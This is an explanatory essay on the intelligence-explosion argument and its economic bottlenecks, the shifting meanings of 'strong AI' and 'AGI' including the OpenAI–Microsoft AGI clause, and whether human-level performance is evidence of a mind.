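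People still use "singularity" for different predictions. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines it as a period of economic growth so rapid that standard economic intuitions start to fail. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity, but he described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His remark fits the accelerating change school and could be true even if no machine ever set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good described.

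### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's reasoning a more careful form. He uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion produced by machines that design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His argument has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
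3. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

He defines "superintelligence" as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades, so his timetable is much looser than Vinge's or Kurzweil's.

Each premise also includes the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one. People might also decide not to build such machines or forbid others to, and the machines might not be motivated to build successors. Chalmers didn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because then he would only be claiming that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. If more intelligent machines turned out to be no better at designing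 machines, his argument would fail.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed enormous luck. Our own existence is little evidence of how much, since anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where that luck occurred. In 2010 Chalmers said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

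Whether the second premise holds depends on how people reach human-level AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks programs, learning methods and artificial evolution are different, because engineers can usually improve them. Large language models come from a learning method, and developers have so far made them more capable by improving the method and using more computing power.

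The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no machine in the series is more than about 22 per cent more intelligent than the designer of the first. In both series, each machine designs a better one, so Good's observation that a more intelligent machine could do this isn't enough to show that an explosion would follow.

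Chalmers thought that gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He pointed out that Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. The example is suggestive, but Turing worked on a problem that few people had attempted, so it doesn't show how much a slightly better designer would add to a field where thousands of able people have already found the easier ideas.

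#### Ability without consciousness

Chalmers kept this argument independent of his belief that a computer could be conscious. He stipulated that "intelligence" in the argument refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave, so Searle could accept every premise. Chalmers wrote that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the rest of the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

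Chalmers also showed that the argument does not depend on general intelligence, an idea some psychologists reject. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. To reach results that people care about, it also requires a connection between programming and other abilities. Chalmers thought an explosion in programming ability would more plausibly improve science than make the machines happy. He considered the extent of such connections an open question.

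### A model of the feedback

The proportionality thesis concerns the size of each step, and we also want to know how quickly the steps would come. Yudkowsky has described the issue as one of "cognitive reinvestment", since a system's ability goes back into producing more ability. A simple equation represents this:

dI/dt = 0.5 × I^k

Here I is the ability of AI systems to improve AI, on a scale where it starts at 1, and t is time in years. The left side is the speed at which ability rises. The exponent k is how strongly present ability affects that speed. Doubling ability multiplies the speed by about 1.4 when k is 1/2, by 2 when k is 1 and by 4 when k is 2.

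The solutions are (1 + t/4)² for k = 1/2, e^(t/2) for k = 1 and 1/(1 − t/2) for k = 2. They give these levels of ability:

| Years from the start | k = 1/2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | no value |

At 1.9 years, ability is about 2.2 in the first case, 2.6 in the second and 20 in the third. In the third case, it becomes infinite at year 2. No real machine could do that, because energy is finite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

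If k is below 1, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth falls each year. If k is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's curves. If k is above 1, the percentage growth rises and ability reaches infinity after 2/(k − 1) years, which is two years for k = 2 and twenty years for k = 1.1. People who disagree about the intelligence explosion mostly disagree about whether k is above or below 1 and whether it would stay there.

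After six months the three curves differ by only about 5 per cent. Measurements of AI ability are much rougher than that, so the early part of an explosion would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress while it was happening.

The model also shows that superintelligence and an explosion are separate predictions. If we count a hundredfold increase in ability as superintelligence, it arrives after 1.98 years if k = 2, about nine years if k = 1 and 36 years if k = 1/2. Even the slowest of these fits Chalmers's timetable of decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which happens in this model only if k is greater than 1.

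### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The usual reason to expect a low k is that good ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that the figure corresponding to k is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries has required more and more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find the figure to be below 1 when they leave out AI's own help with the research.

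These findings don't settle what happens once AI does help. A better AI model can write code for its successor, whereas the products of ordinary industries, such as new wheat varieties, don't do the research that improves them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents the outcome as depending on the balance between diminishing returns, which slow progress, and self-improvement, which speeds it up. The record of other industries is mostly evidence about diminishing returns.

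AI may still help most with the easy ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it stops being useful once it has picked those, however fast it works. If agents are limited in the same way, their early successes would be a poor guide to their later ones. But a taller robot can reach more apples, so we would also need to know how quickly agents are becoming able to find harder improvements.

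METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1 per cent took people roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version people had already heavily optimised, and the models made only small contributions. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, so it may understate what current models can do.

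Another objection is that researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and faster thinking doesn't produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. If each new idea needs an experiment as large as the last, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the chips.

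Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of a process. Suppose training a model requires two steps, each accounting for half the cost. If AI made one step a thousand times cheaper, the total cost would still be just over half the original. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". The acceleration would continue only if AI began to improve the other step too.

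Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help mainly when developers also use more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. With 10 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were building large systems. If chips became scarce, they might look for a different kind.

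We don't know how far clever research can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure this from changes in the prices of labour and computing. A good researcher needs fewer experiments than a bad one because she chooses them better. AI systems might become very good at choosing experiments, but they would still have to run some to find things out.

AI might also ease the shortage of chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only software, those in which it also improves chip designs, and those in which it improves chip manufacturing as well. Even if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion, one of the other two might be strong enough. They would be slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than training a model. There is also a financial loop, in which a more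 capable model earns more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips.

Other limits are political. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers would count a decision to stop building as a defeater, and he thought that motives, rather than technical limits, were most likely to prevent a singularity. He was less sure that a ban could last. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States wouldn't try to prevent such AI because a foreign power might then build it first.

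### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, went from people writing all the code to agents writing and editing whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent. Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models.

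OpenAI's spending on coding agents rose similarly. A company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending going from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that a sharp increase in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and progress no faster if writing code was never what held it back. More lines may also just mean that the code is longer than necessary. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't imply the company learned eight times as much.

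Anthropic came closer to measuring research itself when it compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made about AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a model called Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is getting better at deciding what to do next, an ability sceptics often call research "taste". However, choosing between options at a given moment is only part of running a research programme.

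Estimates of AI's overall effect on productivity vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff estimated their own gain at about four times. An influential 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI had made them less productive. The tools have improved since then, but the study is a reason to be careful with self-reported gains.

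#### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress could now accelerate without more outside resources. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", and it corresponds to k above 1. In their model, it requires that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable
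- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

The first number is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, if we measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. So the second number has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, differ by one point.

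Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI has made them four times as productive since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. The three numbers then multiply to about 0.6, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

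Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, which would make the true product even lower. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain from each point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would have been about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out. The first and third numbers are also rough.

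The estimate is therefore modest evidence that no explosion was under way, and weak evidence about the next few years. Two members of the group wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. By the loosest definition, it is already happening, whether or not k is above 1.

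Full automation wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. If AI did all the research at Anthropic but ideas became harder to find faster than the AI improved, progress would still slow. An explosion could also begin while people still did some of the work, if AI pushed k above 1.

### One without the other

AGI could therefore arrive without a singularity. A machine that matched the median skilled adult at most tasks might add little to AI research, because today's researchers are far above the median. Its owners could run many copies at once, an advantage over hiring people, but the copies would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. If k stayed below 1, such machines could transform offices and hospitals for decades while progress in AI slowed.

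A singularity could also begin without AGI. Chalmers pointed out that the process doesn't have to start at human level, as long as some system can improve itself or design a better one. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would occur mainly in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A system might be very good at making training cheaper but still be unable to run a small shop. If its improvements eventually led to a general system, AGI would be a result of the explosion rather than its cause. If they never did, the acceleration might leave most of the economy largely unchanged, and few people would call it a singularity.

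Vinge's other routes might not involve an intelligent machine. If biologists found a way to make people much more intelligent, those people might find further ways to improve the brain, and the feedback would run through human beings. Brain implants are harder to classify. Chalmers chose to count a person with a computer in her head as artificial, although most people would still call her human. On his classification, she would satisfy the second premise of his argument if the implant made her more intelligent than anyone alive today.

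## How the labels came to be used for one another

Searle used "strong AI" for a claim about programs and minds, but when Kurzweil predicted "strong AI" by about 2030, he meant machines with human-level ability. Both senses are still in use, along with several others. People often gave the term new senses for practical reasons. A small group of researchers also had practical reasons for adopting the name "AGI", one of which was to avoid saying "strong AI".

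### From a claim to a machine

In 1980 Searle contrasted "strong" AI with "weak" or "cautious" AI. As "cautious" suggests, the labels describe how much a researcher claims, not how much a computer can do. The weak claim is that a computer helps researchers study the mind, and the strong claim is that the computer has a mind. The second is stronger in the sense that "all swans are white" is stronger than "some swans are white".

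Searle used the term loosely. In the abstract of the same paper, he applied "strong AI" to any attempt to create intentionality artificially, and in Scientific American in 1990 he called strong and weak AI two "approaches". Within ten years the phrase covered a claim, a project and a school of researchers, and it could easily be extended to the machine that the project would produce.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig changed the definitions in their AI textbook. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an early-2000s edition, defines the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act intelligently, or as if they were intelligent. It defines the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines that do so are really thinking, not just simulating thought.

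The textbook defines weak AI by how machines behave, whereas Searle defined it by how researchers use computers. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, who argued that programs would perform badly, appears in the textbook as an opponent of weak AI. He needn't be one by Searle's definition, because a program that performs badly can still help a psychologist test a theory.

The textbook's version of strong AI also differs from Searle's. Suppose a machine answers every question by looking it up in a list of prepared conversations. If its answers are good enough, it acts intelligently, so under the textbook's strong hypothesis, it thinks. Someone who accepts strong AI in Searle's sense can disagree, because she holds only that running the right program is enough to have a mind, and looking up answers may be the wrong program.

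Russell and Norvig say that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one, as long as their programs work. They compare the question "Can machines think?" to "Can machines swim?" English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, while the equivalent Russian verb applies to ships. The difference doesn't affect how anyone designs a submarine. The researchers' attitude is reasonable for an engineer, but it assumes that whether a machine thinks is mostly a matter of how we use the word "think", which Searle would deny.

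Kurzweil, by contrast, wanted to persuade readers that human-level machines were coming soon. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) reproduces part of an essay he wrote for Forbes that year, which says that AI already runs through the whole economy, since programs route phone calls, land aeroplanes and diagnose heart disease. Kurzweil wrote that he defined this as "narrow" AI, though that doesn't show he was the first to use the phrase. The label let him answer people who thought AI had failed by saying that it had succeeded at one task after another and that "strong AI" would come next.

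The three uses compare as follows:

| | Strong AI | The opposite term |
|---|---|---|
| Searle, 1980 | "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" | Weak AI: the computer is "a very powerful tool" for studying the mind |
| Russell and Norvig | Machines that act intelligently "are actually thinking" | Weak AI: machines can "act as if they were intelligent" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines with broad ability at human level or above | Narrow AI: it "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" |

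In *Against Strong AI*, Tyler suggests that "strong" came to describe machines because outsiders overheard experts arguing about the strong AI hypothesis without understanding much. In his account, they noticed that supporters of machine intelligence said "strong" and sceptics said "weak", and concluded that the words referred to how capable the machines were. Tyler gives no evidence that this happened, but it is plausible, because anyone who meets the phrase "strong AI" without an explanation will probably take "strong" to mean powerful, as in "strong engine". He recommends giving up the term because it is ambiguous and because "strong" is a poor synonym for "smart".

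### How weak AI became narrow AI

Once "strong AI" meant a machine with human-level ability, the obvious meaning of "weak AI" was a machine with less ability than that. Nearly all existing systems were narrow, and Kurzweil had also made "narrow" the opposite of "strong". A reader who already knew "weak" as the opposite of "strong" could easily take "weak" and "narrow" to mean the same thing.

The Open University's free online course *Machines, minds and computers* shows how a summary of Searle can change the meaning of his terms. It describes two possible aims in building intelligent systems. One is to make practical systems that do clever things without accurately imitating mental processes. Such a system might be "quite narrow in scope", for instance good at chess but useless at checkers. The other is to copy mental processes faithfully, which might produce something with a mind. The course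 then says that Searle proposed the terms "weak" and "strong" AI for exactly these two possibilities.

But a researcher who copies mental processes as faithfully as she can to test a theory of memory is doing weak AI as Searle defined it, though the course would put her in the other group. A company that sells a chess program and has no interest in how people think is doing neither weak nor strong AI in Searle's sense. The course says only that practical systems *might* be narrow, whereas the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* treats "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as two names for a system that can solve one specific problem.

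Russell and Norvig's textbook definition makes the labels especially confusing. A machine that could do everything a person can do would confirm their weak AI hypothesis, whether or not it had a mind, but under the encyclopedia's definition the same machine would be the opposite of weak AI.

The encyclopedia article gives "strong AI", "full AI" and "human-level AI" as other names for AGI, but says some academic writers reserve "strong AI" for programs that are sentient or conscious. This narrower sense is closer to Searle's, but it still refers to a kind of machine and leaves out his point that the program alone is supposed to be enough for a mind. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University, defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains, and then uses "strong AI" as another name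 for AGI. A system that only matched a good professional at every task would not meet that definition, though many people would call it an AGI.

### Who named AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud was writing about the danger of arms races, not about philosophy. He argued that people had always limited how fast a country could prepare for war, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A "general replacement for the human brain" would remove that limit. Factories and weapons could then run without people, and a rival would be under pressure to build up or strike first.

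Gubrud's argument required machines that could take over almost any job in industry or war, so *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines AGI partly by its usefulness "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems did not have to be conscious. A machine that plans a battle well is just as dangerous without consciousness. He also discussed Vinge's singularity as something that might follow once machines could help to improve themselves. The first known paper to use "AGI" already separated it from both consciousness and the singularity.

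Few people noticed the term until a second group made it popular. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but decided it was better than the alternatives.

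The accounts disagree about some details, but Gubrud's paper is older than the book by any of the dates they give. Goertzel says that someone told him about the paper a few years later. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Gubrud himself joined an online discussion in about 2005 and said that he had used the term first. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but Burnell and colleagues date it to 2007, the year printed in the book. Huxiu also reports that a series of meetings under the new name began in 2006. Goertzel says that he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference in 2010, but the proceedings of that conference are from 2009.

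#### Why the group wanted its own name

According to Huxiu, by 2000 people were applying "AI" to chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. Researchers who still wanted to build a machine with the full range of human intelligence could no longer convey that goal by saying they worked on AI. They were a small group, and a name would help them find one another and organise meetings. But "Real AI" was a poor choice because it implied to the rest of the field that their work was not real.

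Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using to mean nearly the same thing as "artificial general intelligence". First, its opposite is "weak AI", and calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting. Goertzel pointed out that Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Second, the term already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel described it as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. That definition is closer to the textbook's than to Searle's own, so Goertzel had picked up a later sense of the term even though he avoided it to prevent confusion.

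"AGI" avoided both problems. Saying that a chess program isn't general doesn't insult the person who wrote it, and a researcher can try to build an AGI without having any view about whether it would have a mind. Goertzel also liked the connection with the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He acknowledged that the name had faults, writing that no real system will ever be completely general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

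"Human-level AI" was another name for the goal, which returned to the field's agenda around 2003. The term specifies a level of ability but not the tasks it applies to, and it suggests that machines will at some point be about as capable as people. Gubrud had doubted this in 1997, when he predicted that AI would develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. "AGI" refers to breadth but not to a level, so anyone who uses it has to add one.

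The name soon spread to companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and in 2018 OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, put the term into its charter. The charter's definition of AGI depends on the phrase "most economically valuable work". Researchers could work for years with a definition this loose, but it was much less suitable for a contract.

### The AGI clause

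*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the use of the term AGI in a commercial agreement. In July 2019 OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power and planned to raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's mission, since AGI was considered too important to become one company's private property.

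OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw this as possible leverage over Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI would gain from a definition that was easy to meet, while Microsoft would gain from one that was hard to meet or that OpenAI never used.

Sources disagree on how, or whether, the contract defined AGI. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, a summary of a report by The Information, says the contract used the charter's phrase about economically valuable work. Huxiu says it never defined AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement from the previous year had added a financial test. In the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the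 maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, the total was about $100 billion.

OpenAI expected about $4 billion of revenue in 2024, so even if all of it had been profit, reaching $100 billion would have taken 25 years at that rate. It was losing money, and The Decoder reported that it didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But the quoted test required only the ability to generate the profits. OpenAI might have argued that a new system had that ability before the system had earned anything, and the two companies would then have been arguing about a business forecast.

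The financial test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a definition of AGI. OpenAI had capped what its investors could earn, and under this test Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay them the full amount. As a definition, the test could include a narrow program that only chose advertisements, since such a program might earn $100 billion. It could also exclude a system able to do any job if competitors sold similar systems so cheaply that nobody made much profit.

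The companies rewrote the deal in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end those rights. But Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, and receive 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, only until the panel verified AGI.

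The Decoder pointed out that the companies didn't say who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use, and complained that AGI had become a bargaining chip, a label the two companies could apply or withdraw when it suited them. That seems a little unfair, since the panel at least meant that OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but experts can't do much with a definition as vague as the charter's. Fortune's account of the deal shows how easily the standard can shift. It describes OpenAI's public definition as AI that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a person or better. The charter doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires a system to outperform people, not just equal them. Two months before the deal, Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder.

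In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. In a joint statement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same. Two months later, the companies changed the deal again. OpenAI's (2026) announcement on 27 April doesn't mention AGI. It says that Microsoft's licence will run until 2032 but will no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI will keep paying a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

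Willison read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, read it the same way, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a press report, called it an apparent reference to the clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this reading in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he answered that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. OpenAI can now say that it has built an AGI without taking anything away from Microsoft. Such a statement has fewer consequences for the company than it would have had in 2024, so it is weaker evidence that the company believes it.

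### "Strong AI will arrive by 2030"

In Searle's usage, the prediction that strong AI will arrive in 2030 makes no literal sense, because "strong AI" is the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. If that claim is true, it is true already, even if nobody has written the program yet. The closest prediction that makes sense is that by 2030 someone will have run a program that is enough for a mind.

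Other readers would take the sentence to be about a machine. To see how their readings differ, suppose that three machines exist in 2030. The first is an office system that does almost all desk work as well as good professionals but has no inner life. The second runs a program that gives it the felt experience of a mouse, and it can do no more than a mouse can. The third also has no inner life and only trades shares, but it could earn its owners $100 billion. The table shows which machines would make each reading true:

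| Reading of "strong AI will arrive by 2030" | Office system | Artificial mouse | Share trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has run a program that is enough for a mind (nearest to Searle) | No | Yes | No |
| A machine is conscious | No | Yes | No |
| A machine acts as intelligently as people do and really thinks (nearest to Russell and Norvig) | No | No | No |
| A machine has broad ability at about human level (Kurzweil) | Yes | No | No |
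| A machine far exceeds people in every relevant field (Marine Corps University) | No | No | No |
| A machine is an AGI by the reported profit test | Only if it could earn enough | No | Yes |

Under the first two readings, the answers are the same here but can differ in other cases. Searle thought a machine could have artificial neurons whose chemistry produced experience. Such a machine would be conscious, but its consciousness would not show that a program is enough.

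The readings also differ in how we could check them. We could test the office system against professionals and measure the share trader's profits. We have no agreed test for whether the artificial mouse feels anything, so people might still disagree in 2040 about whether the prediction for 2030 came true.

The ambiguity can also make forecasters appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose three forecasters agree that by 2030 there is a 70 per cent chance of a machine with broad human-level ability, a 10 per cent chance of a conscious machine and a 5 per cent chance of superintelligence. If a survey asks them for the chance of "strong AI" by 2030, and each takes the term to mean a different one of these, they will answer 70, 10 and 5. The forecasters will appear deeply divided, and the average of their answers, about 28 per cent, will match none of the probabilities they agree on.

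## Whether human-level performance is evidence of a mind

Those forecasters gave separate probabilities for a capable machine and a conscious one, but capability and consciousness may be connected. A machine's performance might be good evidence of a mind without being one, as a footprint is good evidence of an animal. Turing thought performance could be enough to show thinking, and Searle denied it. The machines in this dispute were imaginary for decades, but people now have fluent conversations with programs every day.

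### Two senses of "understand"

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot called Z. It runs on ordinary hardware, only performs mathematical operations on its input, and has code anyone can read. It does at least as well as people on every language test anyone will ever devise, apparently without feeling anything. Z is the chatbot version of what philosophers call a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but without experience.

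Goldstein and Stanovsky think that researchers who disagree about whether Z understands mean different things by the word. They offer two definitions:

- A system *functionally* understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
- A system *consciously* understands a task if it functionally understands it and also has felt experience.

Functional understanding requires a system to use information correctly in new cases, not just repeat it. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* describes an early language model that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Someone who understood the first fact could normally answer the second question.

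Distinguishing between performance and having a mind resolves some arguments. Suppose a program sorts letters from patients and picks out the urgent ones as reliably as the best nurse. One doctor says it understands the letters. Another says it can't, because it doesn't know what pain feels like. They may agree about everything the program does and lacks, in which case they disagree only about what "understands" means.

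The doctors might still disagree about whether the program would cope with letters unlike those in the trial, which they could test. They might also disagree about whether it feels anything, and there is no agreed test for that. Searle's original objection doesn't quite fit either definition, because it was about whether symbols mean anything to the machine. However, Nonzero points out that by 2010 Searle was describing his argument as one about "consciousness or intentionality".

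### Block's lookup table

Some philosophers think that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers. In 1981 Ned Block supported this view with an imagined machine. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and sends the next line. It would pass any Turing test that was short enough, but Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster, because it only looks for matching strings.

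If he was right, good conversation doesn't logically prove that the speaker has a mind. The table would have functional understanding of conversation by Goldstein and Stanovsky's definition, but hardly anyone would say that it understood what it was talking about.

But nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible 100-word conversations is

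(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

Most possible 100-word conversations would be nonsense, but if only seven words on average made sense at each point, there would still be 7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁸⁴, sensible ones. That is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and 100 words take less than a minute to say.

Goldstein and Stanovsky reject the table for a slightly different reason. They argue that people can produce infinitely many meaningful texts while hardware can store only finitely many, so a machine that had memorised its answers would eventually fail. This doesn't rule out Block's machine, because a test of fixed length allows only finitely many conversations, though still too many to store in a table.

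If a machine we can build does well in conversations nobody prepared it for, it must therefore work out its answers from something far smaller than a table of conversations. A child can memorise the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 but needs a method to multiply any two four-digit numbers. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers is far too small to store 10⁸⁴ conversations, so it too must rely on patterns that apply in many of them.

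Good performance on new questions is strong evidence that a model has internal structure. But if a test repeats questions from the training text, the model can answer from memory, as a lookup table would. Performance on new questions is weaker evidence of a mind, because the structure might be a large collection of shortcuts, and because people disagree about which structures, if any, are enough for a mind. Researchers can, however, study a real model's internal structure, which Turing's interrogator could not do.

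### Is a language model a Chinese room?

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules that programmers wrote, whereas a language model gets its parameters from training. Nonzero argues that this difference refutes Searle's argument.

Suppose we map animals by deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. During training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, in which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". Nonzero concludes that the model connects words to meanings, whereas the manuals in the Chinese room only turn one meaningless string into another.

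This seems to understate what the manuals must contain. Searle stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and Block's arithmetic shows that no book of ready-made replies could produce such answers. The rules would have to reflect facts about the world, for instance that people eat hamburgers and dislike burnt ones, as Schank's scripts did. The manuals could also contain a language model's numerical weights, and the man could do the calculations by hand, over a great many lifetimes, without learning a word of Chinese. Searle's thought experiment therefore applies to language models as well as it did to Schank's program, and so does the reply that the man is only part of the system.

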